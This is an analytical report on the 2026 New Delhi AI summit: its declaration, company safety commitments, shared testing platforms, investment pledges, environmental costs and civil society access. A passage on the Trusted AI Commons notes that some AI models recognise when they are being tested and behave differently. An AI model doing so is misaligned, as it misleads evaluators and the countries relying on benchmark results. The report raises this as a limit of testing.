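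Companies have kept the demanding promise, on risk thresholds, unevenly, and the modest one, on usage statistics, is not yet due. The modest promise will be easier to check, because anyone will be able to see in June 2027 whether a company has published the statistics. Few outsiders have the expertise and access to judge whether a company set its risk threshold in the right place.

India could have used the summit to ask which companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul. A public list of missing safety frameworks would have required no new treaty or institution, and it would have put pressure on companies whose chief executives were attending.

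At least seven of the original 16 Seoul signatories did not sign in New Delhi, even if the two New Delhi signatories missing from the Asia Group's list were both in the Seoul group. Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and xAI from the United States signed in Seoul but are not among the 11 known New Delhi signatories. More organisations joined the Seoul commitments later, according to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated in February 2025, and the New Delhi list could grow in the same way.

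### What the shared platforms are for

IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list from the Indian government's AI programme, contains 12 documents, including the Declaration and the company commitments. Much of the rest concerns platforms and principles from the working groups. The two most developed proposals are both called commons, meaning a resource that a community shares and looks after.

The Trusted AI Commons came from Ravindran's working group, whose members were governments and international organisations, with no companies. It is meant to be an open repository of tools for making AI safer: benchmarks, methods for probing a system's weaknesses, auditing tools and ways of reducing bias. It is intended mainly for countries that cannot afford to develop these tools themselves. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, gives the example of an official in Nigeria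 or Tanzania deciding whether an AI system the government wants to buy treats people fairly. With a shared benchmark, the official could test the system instead of relying on the seller.

India is to host a small secretariat for the Trusted AI Commons, and an informal steering group is to meet twice a year. CPPR reported that 22 countries and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had endorsed the framework by February. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Britain and Nigeria. Nigeria did not endorse the Declaration, while the United States endorsed the Declaration but not the framework. Support for the Declaration therefore does not reliably show who will help build the platforms.

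The same working group wrote a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It identifies issues that a national AI policy should address, including regulation and access to computing power, and lets each country decide how to handle them. Ravindran said almost none of its supporters would have endorsed a prescriptive version. This is some evidence that the summit would have lost support with firmer wording. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of the Declaration, because telling governments what their laws should contain is a larger demand than asking them to publish a few figures.

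The Global AI Impact Commons, from the working group on economic growth and social good, is a public collection of AI projects that have already helped particular groups, such as farmers, students or patients. Singh and colleagues describe a standard format in which each entry lists a project's results and partners, and the technical skills, staff and money another country would need to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. According to the entry, the tool could work elsewhere because it needs few resources and because India shares a common-law tradition with several African countries, where pilots are under way. An African justice ministry could learn a good deal from such an entry, but the pilots are not evidence that the Commons caused anyone to adopt the tool.

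The other main initiatives are less developed or consist mostly of principles:

| Initiative | Purpose | Support or status |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation | 22 countries in CPPR's count; 25 countries and international organisations in that of Singh and colleagues |
| Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | AI systems that take account of under-represented communities | 20 countries and UNICEF |
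| Principles for skilling and reskilling | Training people for changes in work | 24 countries |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research bodies and pooled research capacity | Ravindran still described it as proposed in June |
| AI for Social Empowerment Platform | Exchange of lessons on using AI in areas such as health and education | In development when the Declaration came out |
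| Principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI | Less waste of energy and water, and ways to measure efficiency | Voluntary; India is a signatory |

Research and civil society organisations also set up a network at the summit to study trustworthy AI in the Global South. The Asia Group counted 15 founding institutions. Ravindran, who is involved, called it an unofficial result that had the IndiaAI programme's blessing but no government backing. It may outlast some of the official platforms because its members already do this research.

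Funding is the platforms' weak point. Ravindran said that the Trusted AI Commons did not receive enough money to develop tools itself, so it would begin by collecting and publicising other people's work. The Impact Commons team was working with philanthropic funders, though he gave no amount. At the summit, António Guterres called for a global fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. A tiny fraction of that would pay for a repository and some testing in neglected languages, but the governments that endorsed the Trusted AI Commons did not provide it.

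### Duplication and follow-through

Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises the argument of Marília Maciel, a digital policy specialist, that India broadened the debate on AI but pushed many of its priorities into working groups and voluntary schemes instead of winning strong political commitments for them. She worried that the new charters, coalitions and platforms would duplicate existing ones, and that earlier summits' initiatives had lacked follow-through. She also said the summit had largely sidelined UN work on digital cooperation and AI governance.

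Some support for the charge of duplication comes from the platforms' own defenders. Ravindran pointed to MLCommons, an industry-funded organisation that already maintains benchmarks and independent tests and is extending them to under-represented languages. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already runs repositories of AI resources. Chandrasekhar and Ávila mentioned the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry of open-source digital tools. The summit's own outputs also overlapped, since the Indian government released six collections of AI case studies, with 170 examples in total, alongside an Impact Commons designed to collect case studies.

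Some overlap can be useful, because MLCommons depends on large AI companies and Ravindran said the OECD's work does not necessarily focus on the Global South. A health ministry in a poor country might reasonably want tests that suit a clinic with slow internet and few digital records. The OECD has agreed to feature material from the Trusted AI Commons in its repositories, which should reduce duplication. The stronger argument for Maciel's criticism is that several small, underfunded repositories are harder to keep up to date than one.

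In discussing the UN, Maciel argued that governments urgently need reliable data on AI's effects on economies, labour markets and education. The first company commitment is meant to supply some of that data, but the companies will decide what to count and how to present it. An independent body could ask every developer for the same figures, which would make them comparable.

Follow-through is easier to judge for the Impact Commons because Singh and colleagues set out what it would need. New submissions must be verified and old entries updated continually. The platform also needs a permanent institution and stable funding, or it will become an unreliable archive. They also want it to include projects that missed their aims, harmed users or closed.

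The last condition matters because a collection limited to proven successes can't show where a service fails, however carefully its editors check each entry. Suppose ten states try an AI service that advises farmers when to plant, and it raises yields in two of them. If the Commons lists only those two, an official elsewhere will think the service is a safe choice. If it also lists the eight failures, the official could see, for example, that the service worked only where farmers had irrigation.

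By these standards the Impact Commons has made a start. It was online with documented projects by April, and Ravindran said in June that it held several case studies. However, Singh and colleagues still saw a need to add the permanent institution, the secure funding and the accounts of failure. They also want evidence that the collection is used, because even a large one would be worth little if no ministry consulted it.

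The Trusted AI Commons was further behind. In June, four months after the summit, its organisers had begun gathering material but had not launched the repository. Ravindran expected an announcement soon and said these were "early days". Four months is not long for an international project, although before the summit the government had promised a move from dialogue to delivery.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila make a more basic objection, that a collection of open tools and data is not a commons unless the people who create and use it have a say in how it develops and value flows back to them. Otherwise, volunteers and public bodies in poorer countries may supply material that large companies use without paying. Wikipedia has faced a version of this problem. AI companies' bots put heavy loads on its systems, and it has begun charging companies for bulk access. One remedy is a licence that requires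 reusers to contribute money or infrastructure. The Trusted AI Commons at least has a planned secretariat and steering group, but CPPR's account of the framework includes no duty for companies to give anything back.

India had another opportunity to build on the summit when it hosted the BRICS countries in September. IAPS had suggested beforehand that India could use the meeting to turn the summit's momentum into structured cooperation among developing countries. The BRICS declaration covered AI among many other topics, but structured cooperation would take more than that. The governments could, for instance, fund the Trusted AI Commons or contribute tests in their own languages.

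### Whether safety was pushed aside

The charge that India sidelined safety is partly about wording. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding part of the Declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the text of the Declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Singh and colleagues report that the working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI in the Global South. The official documents refer instead to the Trusted AI Commons, which is evidently the same project.

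Nobody involved appears to have publicly explained the new name. The change probably came before the summit, since negotiators had nearly settled the Declaration's wording by 10 February. The motive may have been to make the text easier for the United States to accept, since its delegation had complained about talk of safety. If so, it worked only for the Declaration, because the United States did not endorse the Commons. Ravindran's reason for preferring trust as a theme may also be relevant. He said that trust is broader than safety, because AI should be safe and people should also see it as safe.

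The renaming is weak evidence that the project itself changed, because audits, bias tests and attempts to find a system's weaknesses are safety work under either name. But the name affects what people expect. They might not notice if a trust repository lacked tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas a safety repository would look incomplete without them. Public trust can also rise without a system becoming any safer, for instance through good marketing.

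The summit's main documents leave out frontier AI, which is a more serious problem. IAPS contrasted this omission in the Declaration with what company leaders said at the same event. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world could be a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AI that matches people across most tasks could arrive within five years. Altman also proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments may doubt such forecasts, but if they took them at all seriously, their joint statement should have addressed them.

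Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune that participants in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. That is true of the Declaration and the company commitments, but not of the summit as a whole, because the official list of outcomes includes a document on AI and child safety. No title on that list refers to loss of control.

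Defenders reply that the summit dealt with safety in a different form. Ravindran estimated that more than 60% of its events concerned "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", and counted debates about open-source AI among the discussions that build trust. Carnegie India's notes for the interview changed this to more than 60% on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", omitting "access". That omission matters because access was the summit's main theme and could account for most of the total. Ravindran's figure was a rough estimate made in conversation, and it does not show how many sessions were about preventing harm.

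The better defence is that many countries have more urgent priorities. Most countries do not build frontier models, and many lack enough doctors, teachers and officials. Ravindran argued that starting a discussion there with the tiny chance of human extinction is the wrong approach when AI could improve basic services for hundreds of millions of people. For a patient in a rural clinic, the more pressing danger may be a diagnostic tool that misunderstands the local language. The second company promise and the Trusted AI Commons address that kind of danger, which the Bletchley agenda largely did not.

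This is a good argument for adding subjects to the agenda, but a weaker one for removing frontier AI. Ravindran offered no evidence for the 0.0001% figure he used to illustrate the risk of extinction, and people who worry about that risk would not accept the figure. More importantly, frontier models can harm countries that do not build them. A criminal with a powerful hacking model can attack a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in New York, and the Nairobi hospital probably has less money for defence.

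Ravindran's account of events after the summit supports the second point. By June, AI systems could find weaknesses in software by themselves and exploit them in several steps, and one developer had kept such a model from most users. Ravindran thought this was alarming if countries were complacent, but manageable if they used the same tools to repair their software first. India depended on foreign models to do this, and it was unclear whether Indian models could. He suggested that India try to join the two countries that lead in AI, and use access to its large market as leverage in the meantime. He also said that access to the most capable models was becoming something governments negotiate with each other.

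Within four months, the head of the summit's safety group was describing a frontier risk as a question of Indian national security. The February Declaration gave India no agreed position to negotiate from, beyond general statements about affordable access and the importance of security. Supporters could fairly answer that few people had predicted the speed of the change, which Ravindran compared to a "black swan", an event that nobody plans for. But cyberattacks were already a known concern, and the Seoul commitments had called for companies to watch for severe risks before releasing their models.

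Some of the summit's critics and defenders agree about safety more than their dispute suggests. Before the summit, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that safety was essential to all seven of the summit's themes and should not be a separate, optional theme. CPPR similarly describes the Indian approach as an attempt to build safety into development. The Declaration doesn't do this, since its parts on economic growth, science, skills and social empowerment encourage people to use AI but contain no safeguards.

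The Atlantic Council also identified a problem for the platforms: some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A country could run a benchmark from the Trusted AI Commons correctly and still get a misleading result. Detecting this behaviour takes specialists and close access to the system, which a repository of free tools cannot provide.

Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland could combine access with safety at the Geneva summit by starting talks on an international institution, modelled on CERN, that would audit AI models independently and take local conditions into account. Such testing is expensive and often restricted to large companies and state-backed institutes. A shared laboratory would let countries without their own institutes check the models they depend on. But it would need steady funding, which governments have so far not given the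 Trusted AI Commons, and cooperation from developers, who could refuse to take part.

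## Investment pledges and the charge that business dominated

Governments gave the Trusted AI Commons too little money to build its own tools, while companies announced plans in New Delhi to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly on data centres. These plans were pledges rather than signed contracts or money already spent. The two largest run to the 2030s, several build on older plans, and one covers many countries besides India. Critics said the deals turned a summit on AI governance into a trade fair and would tie India more closely to American technology. Supporters usually reply that poorer countries lack capital and computing power, and that the summit attracted both.

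### The main pledges

Companies usually give a data centre's size as the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). India's data centres had a total capacity of about 1.5 GW in 2025, according to Singh and colleagues.

| Company | Amount and period | Purpose | Link to earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion over seven years from 2026 | Large data centres, green power and smaller computing sites across India | Construction had already started at Jamnagar, in Gujarat |
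| Adani Group | $100 billion by 2035 | Data centres that run on renewable energy | Builds on partnerships with Google and Microsoft |
| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030, across the Global South | Data centres, skills, language technology and local projects | Includes $17.5 billion for India, announced in December 2025 |
| Google | $15 billion, plus two funds of $30 million each | A data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam; AI for government and for science | The hub predates the summit |
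| OpenAI and Tata | No headline sum; 100 MW of computing capacity, perhaps rising to 1 GW | Running OpenAI's models inside India | New |

Reliance chairman Mukesh Ambani announced the largest pledge, about $110 billion over seven years, or about $15.7 billion a year if spread evenly. In the speech, published as *Mukesh Ambani, Chairman and Managing Director, Reliance Industries Limited*, he called the money "patient, disciplined, nation-building capital".

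Adani's $100 billion pledge works out at about $10 billion a year if the company spends it evenly from 2026 to 2035. *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), a media release Adani Group filed with the stock exchanges, forecasts that the investment will "catalyse" another $150 billion, which Adani has not itself pledged, in areas such as server manufacturing and cloud services. The release adds the two figures together to describe a $250 billion "ecosystem".

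Adani's release also refers to an "existing 2 GW national data centre" that will expand towards 5 GW. But India had only about 1.5 GW installed in 2025, so much of the 2 GW was probably still planned or under construction. Singh and colleagues put the cost of developing a data centre in India at $7 per watt, which would make another 3 GW cost about $21 billion, less than Adani pledged. Chips and servers can cost far more than the building around them and might explain the difference, but Adani listed servers under the additional $150 billion.

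In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026), Microsoft said it was "on pace to invest" $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade, rather than presenting the sum as a new decision. Digital Watch's *Microsoft pledges $50bn for AI in Global South* reported that the company had invested more than $8 billion in infrastructure serving the region in its last fiscal year. If the $50 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $10 billion a year, a modest increase. Deccan Herald (2026) reported that the total includes the $17.5 billion Microsoft had promised India two months before the summit. That leaves $32.5 billion for the rest of the Global South and any further investment in India.

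Fortune reported new Google funding of $30 million for an AI for Government challenge and $30 million for an AI for Science fund. The Visakhapatnam hub will cost 250 times as much as the two together. Google and Adani are partners in the Visakhapatnam campus, so their pledges may include some of the same buildings.

OpenAI is the customer in its deal with Tata. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the group's IT company, will build the data-centre capacity under a multi-year agreement, according to Rediff's *TCS & OpenAI Partner for 100MW AI Infrastructure*. Singh and colleagues describe the project as a 1 GW data centre, but OpenAI mentions 1 GW only as a potential later size.

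The smaller announcements included a $600 million investment in the Indian cloud start-up Neysa, led by the investment firm Blackstone. The data-centre company Yotta plans to spend over $2 billion on a computing hub with Nvidia chips, according to Ajey Lele in The Wire. Lele thought it was too early to know how much of the promised investment would materialise.

### How the government reached $200 billion and $250 billion

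Official totals changed several times in a few weeks:

- On 30 January, Vaishnaw said that nearly $70 billion was already flowing into AI infrastructure and that this could double by the end of the summit, according to a press report carried by LexisNexis (2026).
- On 17 February, the minister put commitments at up to $200 billion for infrastructure and about $17 billion in venture capital, as Business Today (2026) reported.
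- On 20 February, the infrastructure figure was more than $250 billion, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026) added about $20 billion for venture capital and deep tech, meaning start-ups based on advanced research.
- On 2 March, an official statement went back to "over $200 billion", now spread across infrastructure, models, hardware and applications, as reported in The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026).

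These figures cannot be running totals of companies' public announcements. Reliance pledged $110 billion on 19 February, between the second and third figures, yet the infrastructure total rose by only about $50 billion. Perhaps Vaishnaw knew of the Reliance plan and had already counted it.

The published pledges allow a rough reconstruction of the totals. Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion, enough to account for the "over $200 billion" figure. Adding Microsoft's $50 billion makes $260 billion, but some of that money is meant for other countries. Adding only what Microsoft and Google plan to spend in India gives $242.5 billion, and smaller deals could take the total past $250 billion. In either case, the two Indian conglomerates supply more than four-fifths of the money. Vaishnaw said the figures mattered because "the world has confidence in India's role in the new AI age", but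 they are better evidence of Reliance and Adani's confidence.

The periods the pledges cover are a bigger problem than their sums. In the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026), the government said that more than $200 billion was "likely to flow" into Indian AI over the next two years, or by early 2028. Reliance's pledge runs to about 2033 and Adani's to 2035. At an even pace, the two companies would spend about $51 billion in two years. Even if the $70 billion Vaishnaw mentioned in January was separate from both pledges and companies spent all of it in the same two years, the total would be only about $121 billion. Extending the deadline to the end of 2028 would raise it to about $147 billion.

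India could receive $200 billion by 2028 if companies spend faster at the start, for instance by ordering chips early, and investors who announced nothing in New Delhi make up the rest. But the summit's pledges don't support that target, because they include money that the companies plan to spend years later.

### Whether the summit was a trade fair

*India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, concluded: "Strip away the Sanskrit, and what remains is capex", meaning capital expenditure, here mainly on data centres. It described the investment deals as the summit's clearest results. It noted that the Declaration called for wider access to AI, while the biggest announcements concerned who would build the next layer of a concentrated industry. The chipmaker Intel sponsored even the world-record pledge on responsible AI.

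Fortune reported that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. BOOM later quoted that passage, so the two accounts are not fully independent, though BOOM's writer also attended the summit.

The charge is partly true, because the organisers deliberately built a trade fair and invited the public. If reporters wrote mostly about business, they were following the government's own emphasis on investment. The minister, Vaishnaw, was announcing investment totals on the second day of the summit, four days before the final Declaration became public.

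It is harder to show that the business announcements weakened the governance outcome, because the Declaration's wording was nearly final before Reliance or Adani announced anything at the summit. Companies may have influenced the agenda earlier, but the spending announcements are not evidence of that. Not everyone went to New Delhi for the deals, either. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune that the photo opportunities made the event look like a showcase for Silicon Valley, but that away from the cameras there was "real hunger" to build open-source AI suited to local cultures.

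The AI Now Institute objected to the summit's language as well as the deals. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, a follow-up to the institute's January critique, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) argued that governments and companies had emptied words such as "democratisation" and "sovereignty" of meaning and used them as sales pitches. They wrote that the result was "a preference for spectacle over meaningful impact". Public commitments stayed vague, while the specific announcements, on data centres and a supply-chain pact with the United States, came on the summit's sidelines.

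The contrast they draw is accurate. Reliance named a sum, a period and a site, which is more than any government did in the Declaration. But a company's data centre competes with government funding for public services only where the state uses money, land or tax revenue to attract the company, and Deshmukh and Samdub do not estimate how much India is giving up. Their suggestion to look closely at the deals themselves is more useful. They ask whether countries that supply data, labour and raw materials are in a position to bargain fairly with the largest cloud companies.

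They would instead support language datasets and small models that communities help to design, tools for particular climate problems, and computing power shared by like-minded organisations. These would cost very little compared with a 1 GW data centre, but few would attract commercial investors, so most would need other funding.

### Dependence on foreign technology

Ambani and Adani both called their plans "sovereign". AI sovereignty means a country's control over the AI systems, data and computing power it depends on. Critics doubted that data centres provide much of that control.

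*What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026), an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future, argued that the announcements strengthen the position of American companies, especially in chips and the software that runs cloud services, and would integrate India more deeply into a supply chain that others control. In Open Future's view, the EU has the same problem, and its cooperation with India was modest by comparison, mostly policy dialogue and schemes to help IT workers move.

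The objection is easier to assess one layer at a time. Indian courts and regulators have jurisdiction over a data centre in Gujarat, and Reliance may own the building and generate the power. But if the chips come from Nvidia, the United States can restrict their export, and if the customer is OpenAI, an American company decides which models run there and on what terms. OpenAI's agreement with Tata will let Indian ministries and banks keep sensitive data in the country, but it would not help them if OpenAI withdrew a model.

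Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, raised this risk in a keynote at the summit. According to Fortune, he argued that every government and hospital that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mistral sells an alternative to American models, so he has a commercial interest, but the danger is real for any buyer with a single supplier.

*India’s challenging AI predicament*, a column in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, went further and called the data-centre strategy "disastrous". It said that $200 billion of such investment would do nothing for India's own AI, because the big companies do not share their data or technology. It considered the centres irrelevant to building Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other applications run. It also rejected the government's claim that the centres would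 create many jobs. However, its employment figures concern jobs lost to AI rather than jobs created by data centres. They come from a government think tank, which warned that AI could reduce jobs in India's technology services from 7.5 to 8 million down to 6 million by 2031.

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so "irrelevant" is too strong. Adani promised to reserve "a significant portion" of its AI chips for Indian start-ups and researchers. If it does, the centres could help Indian developers directly. But Adani gave no percentage, price or date, so start-ups cannot yet plan around the promise.

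### The case for capital and computing power

Ambani replied to such criticism that the main constraint on AI is "scarcity and the high cost of compute", not talent or imagination. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues. On this view, a country that waits until it can make its own chips will fall further behind. Kratsios made a similar case in New Delhi, saying that technological self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country.

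This is a serious argument, because very few countries could produce advanced chips, cloud software and frontier models by themselves, and Indian companies that need computing power now would gain nothing from a refusal to buy it. In the Carnegie India collection, Konark Bhandari argues for a middle course in which India does not attempt complete self-sufficiency but becomes hard to replace at particular points in the supply chain. That would give India something to bargain with if other countries threatened to cut it off. One such point could be assembling, testing and packaging central processors, the general-purpose chips that work alongside specialised AI chips. This is easier than making the most advanced AI chips, and demand for the processors has been rising.

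The argument for capital is weaker as a defence of the summit's promise to democratise AI, because building more capacity does not ensure that people with little money can use it. An Indian government scheme addresses this directly by letting start-ups, students and public bodies use more than 38,000 publicly supported AI chips at 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour. At the summit, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 chips "in the coming weeks". That announcement did more for access than most of the private pledges but drew far less attention.

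Other poor countries have even less reason to welcome the pledges. Of the five main announcements, only Microsoft's explicitly sets aside infrastructure money for them, and the company would probably have spent much of that money anyway. A university in Malawi gains nothing from a data centre in Gujarat unless it gets affordable access.

### Water, power and tax

The Indian government had itself warned in its Economic Survey for 2026 that a rapid expansion of AI data centres could put severe stress on the electricity grid and on groundwater. Adarsh Ranjan quotes the warning in a chapter for Singh and colleagues. The chapter is the most detailed account of these risks to come out of the debate about the summit.

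Data centres use water mainly for cooling. The chapter estimates that their consumption in India will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and a guest article, Down To Earth's *India must balance AI innovation with environmental integrity* (2026), repeats the forecast. The numbers behind such estimates do not fit together well:

| Basis of the estimate | Litres per MW per year |
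|---|---|
| Down To Earth's column: over 2 million litres a day for a 100 MW centre | About 7 million |
| Singh and colleagues' figure for a typical centre | 25.5 million |
| 150 billion litres divided by India's 1.5 GW in 2025 | 100 million |

The highest figure may include water that power stations use to generate the electricity, which would explain some of the gap. Cooling methods and climate also vary. Until operators publish measurements from individual sites, the national forecast is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

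The risk to local water supplies is clearer, and it depends more on a data centre's site than on the size of the pledge. Most Indian data centres are in or around Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, where water is already scarce. If a centre there draws on groundwater or the city supply, it competes with households and farmers, whatever the national total. Using seawater or treated wastewater would avoid much of this conflict.

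Singh and colleagues expect data centres' share of national electricity consumption to rise from under 1% to about 3% by 2030. The forecast in the Down To Earth guest article is nearly 5%. Even the lower share could strain the grid, because one very large centre can need close to 1 GW at a single point, which requires its own high-voltage substation. If utilities spread the cost of these substations over all their customers, families will pay part of it through higher tariffs. India's network also loses 16.64% of the electricity generated, more than double the global average. During power cuts, data centres typically switch to diesel generators, so a company that buys renewable power can still pollute the air around its site.

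India's 2026–27 budget also introduced a long tax holiday for cloud providers that use data centres in the country, reducing the tax they owe on worldwide revenue. Many states add cheap land, capital subsidies, lower electricity tariffs or exemptions from stamp duty. The government can argue that it loses no revenue on business that would otherwise have gone to Singapore or the Gulf, but this argument doesn't cover companies that would have come anyway. Microsoft announced its $17.5 billion investment before the budget, so the tax holiday may partly reward a decision the company had already made.

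The critics' strongest argument concerns the law, because it does not depend on forecasts. India's 2006 rules on environmental impact assessment do not explicitly cover data centres, so a company can build one without a comprehensive study of its effects. Government guidelines on efficiency are advisory and carry no penalty, and the summit's principles on energy-efficient AI are also voluntary.

In *Before the first server hums*, the Indian consumer and policy group CUTS proposed that authorities assess a data centre project and its alternatives before granting large public incentives. A site in a dry district may look cheap to the company but leave its neighbours short of water. CUTS also wants assessments to cover clusters of data centres, since five projects that are each manageable can together exhaust the same water source. The assessments would cost little compared with the investments,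 and are best done before construction, when a company can still choose another site.

### Pax Silica

During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative behind June's AI partnership statement. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state responsible for the initiative, presented the signing as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. The declaration refers to "coercive dependencies" without naming China, but Open Future considered China the clear target.

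Pax Silica could make India less dependent on China, but it also ties India more closely to American chips and cloud services. China dominates the processing of many critical minerals and could cut off exports, so new sources would protect Indian manufacturers. Helberg and Open Future can both be right, because they are talking about different dependencies.

Bhandari called India's signing of Pax Silica "a good start" and wanted the government to turn domestic industry into bargaining power next. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reported that by June the group had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean defended the group but listed the usual criticisms of it: that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

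The United States, India, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). They agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to work together to protect them. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) linked the agreement to competition with China.

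India gains little immediately from the declaration. Makhana Mornings, a small Indian business site, pointed out in *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) that it gives India no investment, manufacturing contract or automatic access to controlled technology. The declaration also contains no new list of banned suppliers. The signatories plan to set up working groups, and India's benefit will depend on whether these lead to actual projects. If the framework later restricts Chinese equipment, India could face higher costs before it gets any new factories.

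### What companies had signed, built or spent by December 2026

The clearest progress since the summit is at Reliance's site in Jamnagar. On 10 June, Reliance and Meta announced an agreement for a 168 MW data centre, which Reliance will build within two years and Meta will lease (The Pioneer, *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*, 2026). Meta has an option to expand. The agreement is much firmer than a pledge because it has a named customer, a size and a delivery date.

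The agreement also addresses some of the complaints about resources. The centre will run on renewable energy and use desalinated seawater for cooling. Meta will pay all the energy and water costs, according to Tech Times' *Meta Lands First India AI Data Center* (2026). However, these terms apply to only one coastal site, and an inland centre, such as one near Hyderabad, could not use the same cooling method.

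Reliance had begun building at Jamnagar before Ambani spoke in February, and he promised more than 120 MW there in the second half of 2026. At its annual meeting in June, the company still expected a 120 MW facility by the end of the year, Yadav (2026) reported in *Reliance AGM 2026*. That deadline is the first test of the pledge.

If the two Jamnagar projects are separate, they total 288 MW. At $7 per watt, they would cost about $2 billion to build, less than 2% of Reliance's $110 billion pledge, though chips would raise the cost considerably. Much remains to be built, which isn't a sign of failure in the first year of a seven-year plan. But the announced total is little guide to the pace of construction.

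Among the other main announcements, the agreement between OpenAI and Tata had a customer from the start. Microsoft's $8 billion had already been invested before the summit, and across the Global South as a whole, so it cannot be credited to the summit. The summit may have helped Reliance find Meta as a tenant, or the two may have made the deal anyway. They were already partners, since Meta had invested $5.7 billion in Reliance's Jio Platforms in 2020.

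The Meta agreement is also relevant to the argument about sovereignty. In their joint statement, the companies said the centre would "serve Meta's global infrastructure", meaning its core business and AI work. India will gain construction work, rent for Reliance and some technical jobs. The 168 MW will count towards national data-centre capacity, but Indian researchers will gain no computing power unless Meta or Reliance shares it.

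## Civil society's part in the programme and the decisions

Civil society groups complained that they had far less access than company executives, who presented their investment plans in New Delhi at an event that heads of government also attended. Amnesty International said that strong engagement by civil society and affected communities on rights had been "woefully absent from the start". However, the organisers had admitted the public and included sessions run by civil society groups in the official programme.

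Critics often combine complaints about entry to the venue, places on the programme and influence on the outcome, but the evidence for each is different. India did better than earlier hosts on entry, except on one day, and it gave civil society many places on the programme, though few prominent ones. The critics are largely right that civil society had little influence on the outcome.

### Entry to the venue

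New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and it had 250,000 registrations. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings essay, puts attendance at 100 for Bletchley Park and more than 1,000 for Paris.

Open entry changed who attended. In *Dreams and Realities in Modi’s AI Impact Summit*, Ganesh (2026), a Cambridge researcher, describes sitting beside young people who recorded entire panels on their phones and took notes furiously. Several entrepreneurs started talking to Ganesh, then walked away when they learned there was no money, computing power or data on offer. Tata Consultancy Services brought 1,553 rural women for a training programme. A Computing reporter saw busloads of women from villages and thought the first few days seemed accessible to all (*On the ground at India’s AI Impact Summit*).

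The openness also brought publicity. *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, an assessment by the Brazilian digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, says that many people in India and Brazil heard about a global AI summit for the first time. But most of the coverage was about chief executives and Modi's industrial policy, and very little was about civil society's views.

These are real benefits, but most visitors came to learn, find work or look for investors. A farmer who tries a crop-advice service at an exhibition may benefit from it without having any say in the rules for such services.

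The main exception to open entry was 19 February, the leaders' day. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, write that the organisers barred civil society from attending on the day Modi spoke, although senior company executives were there alongside heads of state. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, speaking on a panel at the summit, welcomed the end of the invitation-only format but found it paradoxical that civil society had to stay away when the technology executives arrived.

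Security does not explain why executives could come in and civil society could not. It is an ordinary reason to keep crowds out of a building full of heads of government, but a dozen vetted people from unions, rights groups and universities would have added little to the security staff's work.

The exclusion probably did not change the Declaration, because negotiators had nearly finished the text by 10 February. But civil society groups lost visibility and a day in the same building as the ministers and chief executives they wanted to persuade. Hickok and colleagues think the lasting image of the summit is of Modi holding hands with a row of male, mostly American technology executives.

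Nelson also objected to the dates. Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the summit's second day, and Ramadan began the same week. Alanoca and Okolo say this physically excluded important participants. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people this avoidable clash kept away. It probably mattered less to diplomats, who travel when their governments send them, than to researchers and staff of small organisations, who would have had to give up a family holiday.

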